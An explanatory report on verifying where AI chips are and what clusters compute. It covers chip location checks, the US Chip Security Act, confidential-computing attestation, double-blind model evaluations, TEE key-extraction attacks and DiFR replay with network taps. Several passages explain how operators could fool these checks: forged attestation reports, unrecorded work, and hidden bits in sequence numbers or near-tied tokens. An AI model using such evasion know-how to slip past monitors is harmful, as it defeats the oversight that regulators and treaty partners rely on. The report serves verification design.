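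NVIDIA is making a voluntary service a condition of purchase for the affected customers. But Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't specify which chips the requirement covers or what happens to companies that refuse. No outside party has checked the 100,000 figure. NVIDIA also plans to visit customer sites after delivery, which would help catch a neocloud that installed the software on some of its chips and sold the rest.

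NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome, because it will be checking its own customers and could lose a buyer with each serious finding. A regulator would have more reason to trust the results if it could run the landmarks itself.

### Lucid Computing and Sovereignty Certificates

Lucid Computing, the startup that runs the attack testbed, also offers location proofs, and the Sovereignty Certificates standard covers similar claims. The same limits apply to any such certificate, because a signed document that names a country is only as reliable as the measurement and the key behind it. A standard format doesn't make either more reliable.

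A buyer could judge these products, and NVIDIA's, by placing chips at known sites and counting how often the software gave the wrong country and how often it raised false alarms. A system that checks 100,000 chips a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would send investigators 100 false alarms a day. The buyer would then have to repeat the test against people who own the hardware and are free to take it apart, because good accuracy with honest customers is little evidence that a product would work against smugglers.

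### The US Chip Security Act

Demand for these products may soon depend on American law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would make exporters check that advanced chips have not gone to prohibited countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

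A detailed later version appears in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Michigan congressman offered to the annual defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent abroad or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of these:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
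- Periodic declarations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips.
- Timing checks through a trusted landmark server.
- Another method that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The declarations, which the amendment calls "attestations", are statements by companies, unlike the signed hardware reports that confidential computing relies on. An American cloud company could therefore comply without installing location software if Commerce accepted its declarations. The Secretary could vary the requirements by region and company, and could waive them if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and certain other conditions applied.

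The law's details affect how much evidence it would produce. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knew the date could return missing chips before the visit or hide unauthorised ones. Rehman also notes that the first version of the bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, half as long as the later text.

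The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under the June amendment, Commerce "may" require these reports. The amendment also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. A location check would be much less useful if operators did not have to report failures.

The bill has not yet become law. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to include it in the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the bill had changed little, but lawmakers had not released the final wording, and Congress still had to pass the package. It has passed a defence bill of this kind every year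 for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could do the checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment.

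The release of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's view that verifying a chip's location is feasible at a basic level. The complaint that the technology is "untested" is still fairer, at least if it means untested against owners who try to cheat.

### Would a location check create a back door?

A *back door* is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. NVIDIA has insisted that its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

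That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in the section *directs* the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The clause does not ban kill switches.

The timing check itself gives little access to the chip, so calling the basic method a back door is wrong. A chip that signs a random number doesn't reveal its owner's data or model, and the landmark can't use the reply to control the chip. Transformer also notes that delay-based tracking needs neither a kill switch nor an encrypted back door.

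Location verification could introduce security problems. The software that responds to landmark servers has to accept messages from outside, and a bug in it might let an attacker do more than ask for a signature. A central record of where advanced chips are would be valuable to a hostile government. Publishing the source code, as NVIDIA did for its monitoring program, lets customers look for some of these problems, but they would still have to trust the firmware inside the GPU.

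Opponents also worry about losing sales. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips, and foreign buyers may choose another supplier if they think the US government is watching them through their hardware. Transformer reports this concern but notes that Chinese competitors such as Huawei remain far behind in quality and scale. A customer might reasonably object to a foreign government tracking its equipment even if the software had no security flaws.

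The June amendment also does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to a chip. This answers some complaints about cost and delay, and it suits products that use existing keys. But the law would not itself force chip makers to add stronger physical protection for those keys.

The bill also wouldn't make a smuggled chip stop working. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter proposal next year, which would require advanced processors to have operating licences and to verify them before connecting. Opponents could fairly call that a form of remote control, and supporters of the current bill would need a different defence for the stricter one.

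## Could confidential-computing companies supply AI verification?

To check a chip's location, a verifier needs software that can request a signature from the chip and check that it is genuine. Several companies already sell such software to banks, hospitals and government agencies that run sensitive work on computers they don't control. Their products can give a regulator good evidence of what ran on one machine, but much less about the rest of a data centre. They also aren't designed to withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

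### What the companies sell

The simplest product is private inference. The customer sends questions to an AI model running inside a TEE, and the cloud company's administrators can't read them. Edgeless Systems (2026), a firm in Bochum, Germany, sells such a service, Privatemode AI, which runs on NVIDIA hardware. The firm says it built the service on technology that already protects Germany's electronic health record system and the data of 50 million patients.

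Other customers want to run their own programs. Anjuna Security (2026) sells Seaglass, which moves existing programs into TEEs without changing their code and provides attestation for them. Seaglass already worked on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and in August 2026 Anjuna extended it to AMD servers in customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection.

Fortanix (2026) sells *key release*. A customer encrypts a model or dataset and stores the key in Fortanix's key manager. When a machine requests the key, Fortanix's software checks the machine's attestation report and releases the key only if the report shows that a genuine TEE is running approved software. A machine with altered software can't decrypt the file. Fortanix says businesses can use this to run AI companies' proprietary models on their own premises without exposing the weights. Mithril's AIGovTool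 had the same aim, but Fortanix's product also covers GPUs and works at sites cut off from outside networks. AIGovTool's off-switch wouldn't work at such a site, because the model's owner couldn't approve each query.

Opaque, which grew out of a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest to selling verification itself. It wanted to give customers cryptographic evidence of "what ran, where it ran, and under which policies", according to a company statement quoted in Dumitrescu's *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*. A funding round in February valued the company at about $300 million, according to Opaque (2026). In May it bought technology for confidential model training from an Abu Dhabi research institute (SiliconANGLE, *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII*, 2026).

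Then in October the AI developer Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque and take on its team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Opaque may well improve Anthropic's security, but it is no longer a plausible independent verifier, because Anthropic is one of the companies a regulator would want to check.

Tinfoil (2026) has worked with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on a more direct governance use. In their arrangement, an auditor runs tests inside a TEE that holds a developer's model. The auditor can record the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes. The weights never leave the TEE, and the software restricts and monitors what the auditor takes out.

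Edgeless, Anjuna, Tinfoil and Fortanix were all still making announcements under their own names in 2026. Fortanix launched a joint product for cloud providers with Rafay Systems as late as 12 November (Rafay Systems, *Rafay and Fortanix Help Neoclouds, Sovereign AI Clouds and Enterprises*, 2026).

### OpenMined's double-blind tests

Since 2017 the nonprofit OpenMined has developed PySyft, software that lets two organisations run a computation together without showing each other their data.

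In AI testing, the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, and the developer wants to protect its model's weights. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's ordinary service, the developer can see them, and they may end up in a later model's training data. That model could then score well because it was trained on the answers. If the developer gives the evaluator the weights instead, it risks losing a very expensive asset.

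OpenMined first tried to solve this problem in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes a rehearsal in which GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

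The second attempt used real secrets. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content, with prompts written for Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

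For regulation, a verifier would also have to compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash the developer's public servers report. Otherwise a developer could submit a safe model for testing and sell a different one.

### Whose signature does the evaluator trust?

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the Google test worked. AVERI wants to send a secret prompt to a machine in Google's cloud. The machine has an Intel CPU, whose TEE technology is called TDX, and one NVIDIA H100. Before it sends anything, AVERI has to rely on several parties in turn:

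| Step | Whom AVERI has to trust |
|---|---|
| The CPU signs a report on the software in the protected virtual machine | Intel, which certifies the CPU's key and writes its closed firmware |
| The GPU signs a separate report on its own state | NVIDIA, which certifies the GPU's key and supplies reference values |
| Google's service verifies the attestation report and signs the result | Google |
| AVERI compares the measurements with the values it expects | Whoever built the software and published those values |
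| AVERI and Google each approve the code that will run | Each relies on its own review, as far as it can read the code |

As in AIGovTool, the attestation report authenticates the encrypted connection, so only the machine that AVERI has just checked can read the prompt. After the test, the evaluator gets the results and the operator shuts the machine down.

Intel's signature doesn't cover the GPU. Software inside the virtual machine has to request the GPU's report and set up the encrypted link to the GPU. AVERI therefore relies on the CPU's report even to verify the GPU. If someone forged the CPU's report, a genuine signature from an H100 wouldn't show that this H100 was doing the work.

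The code review was harder than the signatures. A developer's inference code contains trade secrets, so Google might not want AVERI to read all of it. OpenMined's solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and excludes anything that could send data over a network. AVERI could then be fairly confident that the hidden code wasn't copying its prompts, without knowing what the code did.

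This didn't fully work in the Google test. Gemini depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system image and get the same hash, because Google's build process takes private signing keys as an input.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also acknowledge that relying on Google's attestation service requires more trust in Google. In this test Google developed the model, ran the cloud, published the operating system and signed the verification result. AVERI could reasonably accept this, since its main worry was that prompts would leak into training data. A regulator that suspected Google of cheating would want someone else to at least publish the operating system and sign the result.

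### What could a regulator reuse?

A regulator could take over the checking quite easily. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services in 2024 but point out that anyone could run one. A regulator that ran its own would still depend on the chip makers' certificates, but it wouldn't have to rely on the cloud company to judge whether a machine had passed.

*Reproducible builds* would help decide what counts as a pass. Compiling the same source code twice normally produces slightly different files, because details such as the date end up in the result. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file with an identical hash. Trask and colleagues note that one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Two governments that distrusted each other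 could each rebuild the software and compare results. They couldn't do this for the lowest layers, because Intel and AMD keep the firmware of their security processors closed.

Cloud companies have also begun to publish what their confidential machines may run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). A regulator could require a similar list and add a *transparency log*, a public record that accepts new entries but reveals any attempt to change old ones. An operator then couldn't secretly approve a different model for a short time and remove it from the list before an inspection.

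Ordinary attestation serves a customer who is connected at the time, but a regulator may need to check the work months later. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents an open-source system from Nokia Bell Labs that addresses this problem. A program in a TEE creates a signing key when it starts, and the TEE's attestation report authenticates that key. The program then signs a certificate describing the work and its inputs and outputs. Anyone can check the certificate later, even after the TEE has shut down. The certificate can also record where the computation took place and how much energy it used, although the paper demonstrates these two measurements only with proof-of-concept methods.

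People would still need to operate these parts. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind testing more than computing costs do. If a developer changed its serving software every weekday and each change took as long to approve as the 2024 rehearsal, the meetings alone would take more than two hours a week per model.

### The customer's problem and the verifier's problem

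A bank that rents a confidential-computing server chooses the software and decides who gets the keys. In AI governance, the server's operator makes both decisions, even though it is the party that verification is meant to check.

Anjuna and Fortanix have moved closer to this situation by selling products for customers' own data centres, but their buyers mostly want protection from rogue staff and hackers. A company required by a regulator to install Seaglass might have a reason to attack it, unlike one that buys it to protect its own records.

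Research systems often exclude the same problem by assumption. Akkus and Rimac leave physical attacks out of scope and assume that a model's owner doesn't collude with the provider that runs the certification service. An AI developer with its own data centre could fill both roles, leaving no second company that could refuse to collude. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user, because only the two together could defeat the protections.

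The privacy that customers pay for can also hinder a verifier, because a TEE hides work from everyone outside it. An operator could run a prohibited job in one, and an inspector would see only encrypted data. This is manageable if the verifier can require approved software in every TEE, but it is a real disadvantage if the operator can start confidential machines freely and choose which ones to disclose.

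### Physical attacks on TEEs

In autumn 2025 researchers showed that the owner of a server can attack its confidential-computing protections without the chip maker's help. Two independent papers published on the same day described attacks called Battering RAM and WireTap. According to *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security*, the attacks exposed further limits of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On 28 October researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers, including those with Intel's TDX, the technology in the Google test. SC Media reported that the researchers came from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix.

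TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system's kernel. The server's owner has both, while a remote hacker would struggle to get physical access. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. That would not deter a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, repeats an estimate that the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives about 15.

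The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. For a verifier, this is more serious than the loss of one customer's data, because an operator who could forge reports could claim to be running any software. The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. SC Media reports that stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is consistent with the GPU's dependence on the CPU's report. But the published accounts describe keys taken from Intel and AMD processors, not from NVIDIA's GPUs, so this attack does not break a location check that relies only on the GPU's own key.

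AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its earlier position that its protections don't cover such attacks either. There was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reports both companies' replies. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. Intel can't repair the memory-encryption hardware with an update, according to the forum post. NVIDIA's assurances about the H100's memory don't help if the false report comes from the CPU.

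Chip makers fix many flaws that attackers can exploit through software. In February 2025, for example, Google reported a weakness in the way AMD processors checked updates to their internal code. After a fix, a verifier can refuse any machine with old firmware, because the attestation report includes the firmware version. An attacker who can forge the report can get past this check by listing the newest version.

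A verifier could limit the damage by keeping a register of chips and checking whether any one chip is being used to attest for too many machines. It could also seal servers in enclosures that destroy the servers' keys when opened. The enclosures would have to come from a different kind of company, since Fortanix, Anjuna and the others sell software.

### What attestation leaves out

Even with trustworthy keys, these products don't add up the work of a whole cluster. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. The verifier would need a report from each server every time that server's software changed, plus a trustworthy record of what the server did between reports. CACTEE's certificates could supply part of that record if the operator withheld none of them.

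OpenMined's tests each used one GPU for a short time, whereas Baker and colleagues are concerned with work that takes thousands of chips several months. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters, which they will need for the largest models. The 2024 rehearsal also raised the concern that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model, a problem that doesn't arise with a single GPU.

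Attestation services cannot find undeclared machines, and some declared machines may be unable to provide an attestation because AI companies use several kinds of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. TPUs did not support confidential computing when that article appeared. If a regulator relied only on NVIDIA's attestation, developers would have a reason to do undeclared work on other chips.

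AVERI had to trust Intel, NVIDIA and Google. All three are American, so under an agreement between the US and China, China would have little reason to accept their signatures as proof of what an American data centre was doing. The US would presumably likewise distrust a report signed by a Huawei chip. Reproducible builds don't solve this, because they cover the software above the chip, not the chip itself.

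Baker and colleagues list the work needed for a root of trust that both sides could accept. Engineers would have to publish thoroughly vetted designs for the security circuits and develop a way to scan finished chips to check that they match their designs. Chip makers would then have to adopt the designs, and states might have to replace insecure chips already in use. None of the confidential-computing products described here is designed to provide such a root of trust. Baker and colleagues think monitoring devices outside the chips may suit existing data centres better, since both sides could inspect the devices before installation and some versions would work with chips that neither side trusts.

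## Can devices outside the chips record what a cluster computed?

Amodo, the hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that would check a cluster's work without relying on reports from the chips. The pilot puts network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Separate hardware would then rerun a sample of the work, and a statistical test called DiFR would check whether the results match.

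DiFR has done well in laboratory tests, and companies already sell network taps for other purposes. But Amodo's account of the pilot, written after July 2026, gives no results, and several parts of the wider system exist only as designs. Taps at the edge of a cluster also miss any work whose results never leave it.

Amodo would like operators to be able to prove that a cluster serves a particular tested model, that it does only inference (running a finished model) and no training, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. It wants companies and governments to say which of these claims matter most, because some verification tools work for only one claim.

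### Why some designers don't trust the chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya plans for an agreement between rival states, each of which may be colluding with its own chip companies. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

Inspecting the other side's chips wouldn't be enough to make their signatures trustworthy. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The circuit's layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, but according to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

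Cankaya would rather have both sides rely on parts they can examine. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It has no circuits that could hide a program. He wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

In exchange, the system needs a lot of physical security. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the tap cables, radio and sound emissions, and everyone who goes in. Two governments might agree to that in a treaty, but a regulator seems very unlikely to demand it from every company that rents out GPUs.

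### From the cable to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a prompt to a monitored cluster. In Cankaya's scheme, the rest goes as follows:

1. The tap sees the prompt go in and the answer come out, mixed with all the other traffic on the cable. It hashes the data in small groups of packets.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
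3. The prover stores the original traffic. It also writes a manifest, which says which hashes belong to which job.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The prover feeds the matching data into a sealed replay facility inside its own data centre. The facility checks the data against the hashes and runs the job again.
6. The facility reports whether the job was what the prover claimed and whether it complied with the rules.

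The verifier never sees the prompt or the answer, but the hashes commit the prover to its account of every job before it learns which ones the verifier has picked, so it can't change that account later. If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the job gives a different output, someone has to investigate, because the cause may be a false manifest or a technical fault.

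The prover must store a large but not impossible amount of data. A chatbot usually streams its answer one token at a time, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that each token carries about 200 bytes of formatting. A cluster that sends out a million tokens per second would produce about 17 terabytes a day, or a little over 6 petabytes a year.

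### Why a rerun gives different numbers

The replay is not simple because the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

The differences come from rounding. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU makes the same kind of error, but far smaller. The order in which it adds numbers depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests it is handling. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

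DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") allows for this by measuring how far apart the two calculations are. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible token *i* a score *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>. The software adds random noise *g*<sub>i</sub>, multiplied by a setting called the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>i</sub>

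The noise isn't really unpredictable, because the software generates it from a starting number called a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. It then feeds the prover's finished text through the model and works out which token it would have picked at each position. If the prover claims token *c* and the verifier would have picked token *v*, the difference is

*δ* = *z*<sub>v</sub> − *z*<sub>c</sub>.

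If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is zero. If the verifier's token scores 9.02 and the prover's token scores 9.01, they were nearly tied and rounding probably explains the mismatch. If the prover's token scored only 6.50, the mismatch would be much more suspicious. DiFR caps very large differences, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. Checking a text also takes less computing time than generating it, since the model can process the finished text all at once, often with three to five times the throughput.

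### How well DiFR works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They collected roughly a million tokens from each configuration, including honest runs on different GPUs and runs with a deliberate change, such as *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money.

The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was the hardest to check. The table shows how well DiFR separated altered runs from honest ones while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

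| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory of the text stored in 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract reports a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, which is correct but averages over all possible false-alarm rates. A verifier checking thousands of jobs can't accept many false alarms, so the stricter 0.98 is more relevant.

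These are small changes to the right model. A completely different model should produce mismatches more often and be easier to detect. Nobody needs to catch a temperature change of 0.1, but DiFR's failure to detect it shows that variation among honest machines can hide a real difference. DiFR detected even this change within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover. Amodo's pilot may well have these easier conditions because it uses a single rack of one type of GPU, but a treaty verifier might not have them.

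The parties would also have to agree on what counts as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the output of one legitimate inference program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit change did, so Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison. They also checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to the reference, but three others differed more, and two of those three used an older template for formatting prompts. A poor score can therefore reflect different settings rather than cheating.

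One simple way for a provider to disguise a quantized model is to adjust the temperature until the text looks about as predictable as it should. In one experiment, this defeated a simpler test but not DiFR.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the numbers inside the model. The prover saves a compressed sample of them with each answer, and the verifier calculates the same sample. This version scored 0.99 on the strict measure for 4-bit weights after only two tokens. However, a prover could write any text, run the right model over it and save a matching sample, so the method can't show that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where confidence matters most.

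They have published software that works with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They had not tested speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts the answer and a large one checks it. The experiments covered only inference, so they don't show that a verifier could replay a training run.

Cankaya thinks an exact match is possible without slowing down the prover. The prover would record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. The replay facility could then copy the original order of additions, even on a different kind of processor. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, using an emulator he had not yet optimised for speed.

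### How many jobs must the verifier check?

Fortunately for the verifier, it can rerun a small share of the work. Suppose it checks each job with a probability of 1%, and the prover has hidden 300 false jobs among the honest ones. Each false job has a 99% chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95.

The verifier can use the same formula to calculate how many checks it needs. If 1% of all jobs are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the cluster, so the share of jobs that need checking falls as clusters grow.

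Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a government that wants to stay in an agreement, because it could lose more from one confirmed violation than it gained by cheating. He relies on a result from cryptography about "covert adversaries", who will cheat only if they expect to avoid detection.

The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every false job it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. DiFR might work less well on short answers, since it needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to detect a subtle change. The verifier could combine many short answers into one test, but a single false answer might then go undetected among genuine ones.

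The formula also omits false alarms. If a cluster runs a million jobs a day, a 1% sample is 10,000 checks, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest work would raise 100 false alarms a day. The verifier could retest the flagged jobs with more tokens, but the two sides would still need a procedure for the few that still failed. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame real violations on faulty equipment, while a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

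A prover may also need only a few false jobs, and with ten it has a 90% chance of escaping detection in a 1% sample. The verifier can sample only from the record, so the 95% figure doesn't cover work that was never recorded.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties. A prover who controlled a tap could leave out traffic, and a verifier who controlled it could steal traffic. An April 2026 paper by Cankaya and four co-authors proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to address both dangers.

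The device would sit just inside the data centre, after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. It would hash the contents of each packet and remove hidden messages from the rest of the packet. For instance, a prover could hide a few bytes of a secret result in the sequence number that starts every internet connection. That number is supposed to be unpredictable, so nobody could tell the hidden bytes from random digits.

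A component called an *active warden* would overwrite such numbers with new random ones. But whoever chose the new numbers could hide messages in them too, so Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol. The prover and verifier each choose a number and commit to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal and combine the numbers, so neither can control the result.

The prover and the verifier each bring their own processors and use optical splitters to observe what the other's processors send. The verifier's device can therefore calculate the hashes while the prover checks every bit that leaves. Before the hashes reach the verifier, another warden resends them at new times, in case the original timing carried a message.

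The designers want this to work for clusters of 100,000 AI chips or more. One link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, or millions of packets, per second. The designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with fairly cheap parts. That seems plausible, but a device that could withstand a hostile government would need far more testing.

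The parts of the system are at very different stages:

| Part | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Copying traffic from a cable | Commercial products exist. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network |
| Active warden | Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable network switch. Nobody has built one in fixed circuits, which would be harder to hack |
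| Hashing at full network speed | Researchers have published circuit designs, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| DiFR | Working open-source software, tested on three models |
| Secure Gateway Device | Design only |
| Replay facility that both sides accept | Design only |
| Amodo's pilot with taps and DiFR | Under construction |

### What Amodo has published

Besides the pilot, Amodo lists separate projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. Of the first three, tap design has the most developed published work. Cankaya describes a technical assessment in which Amodo compared types of tap on measures including reliability, delay and how much light they take from a cable.

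A splitter sends part of the light signal to the tap, and the original receiver makes errors if too little is left for it. Amodo is studying whether splitters still work in realistic conditions at 53 billion to 112 billion signals per second, the speeds of the networks inside AI clusters. If splitters work at those speeds, verifiers could add taps inside clusters quickly and at a realistic cost. Otherwise, they may have to rely on taps at the edge.

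According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has also built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to limit how much data a tray of chips can send. Large training runs need chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while inference mostly needs to send out text, so a strict limit could block large training runs and still allow inference. The paper also reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. A limit doesn't require stored traffic or replay, but it can't show which model a cluster is running.

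Amodo's overview mentions packet hashing and power analysis without explaining its methods or giving results. *Fides*, an open-source project by another developer, implements a packet-hashing tap in software, which helps test the logic but not the hardware. Power readings could help check the taps. If a rack used full power all night while its tap recorded only a few thousand tokens, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. Cankaya mentions a demonstration by two other researchers, Hausenloy and Li, in which a language model used power, temperature and similar readings to judge whether a cluster was training or doing inference.

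### Work that never crosses a tap

A tap at the edge of a data centre can't record a training run that takes place entirely inside. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit and aim to stop the prover from getting the results out, reasoning that a secret model is of little use if it can never leave the data centre or answer queries. If the prover tried to serve the secret model to customers, the answers wouldn't match a replay of the declared model.

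This reply is good when the result is a large model but weaker when it is a piece of knowledge. An engineer who learned from a secret experiment that one training method works better than another could remember it and walk out. The guards would have to control who could see results inside the building as well as who carried out disks.

Verifiers could also make the monitored area smaller. For inference, Cankaya suggests tapping each group of a few hundred chips, so that a secret job using several groups would have to send data through a tap. Training is harder to monitor this way because it may use the whole cluster. Verifiers would need either a very large monitored area or taps on the much faster networks between the chips.

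Taps are much cheaper at the edge than on the internal networks. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that edge taps would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, and expects taps on the internal networks to need a gradual rollout. Memory wipes could add another check by limiting the data a machine can retain from a secret job.

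### Hidden messages in permitted traffic

A prover might instead hide its results in traffic that looks normal. The gateway deals with packet headers and timing but doesn't alter prompts, which can contain almost anything, so outsiders could use them to send secret instructions or data into the cluster. Replay is supposed to stop the results from leaving, because the answers have to match what the declared model would have written.

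With DiFR, that match is close but not exact. If about one token in 50 had two acceptable values and the prover could choose freely between them, every 50 tokens would carry roughly one hidden bit, and a billion tokens would carry about 2.5 megabytes. A research report would easily fit in that space, but smuggling out a large model would take an enormous amount of text. Exact replay would remove this hidden channel, which is probably the best reason to pursue it.

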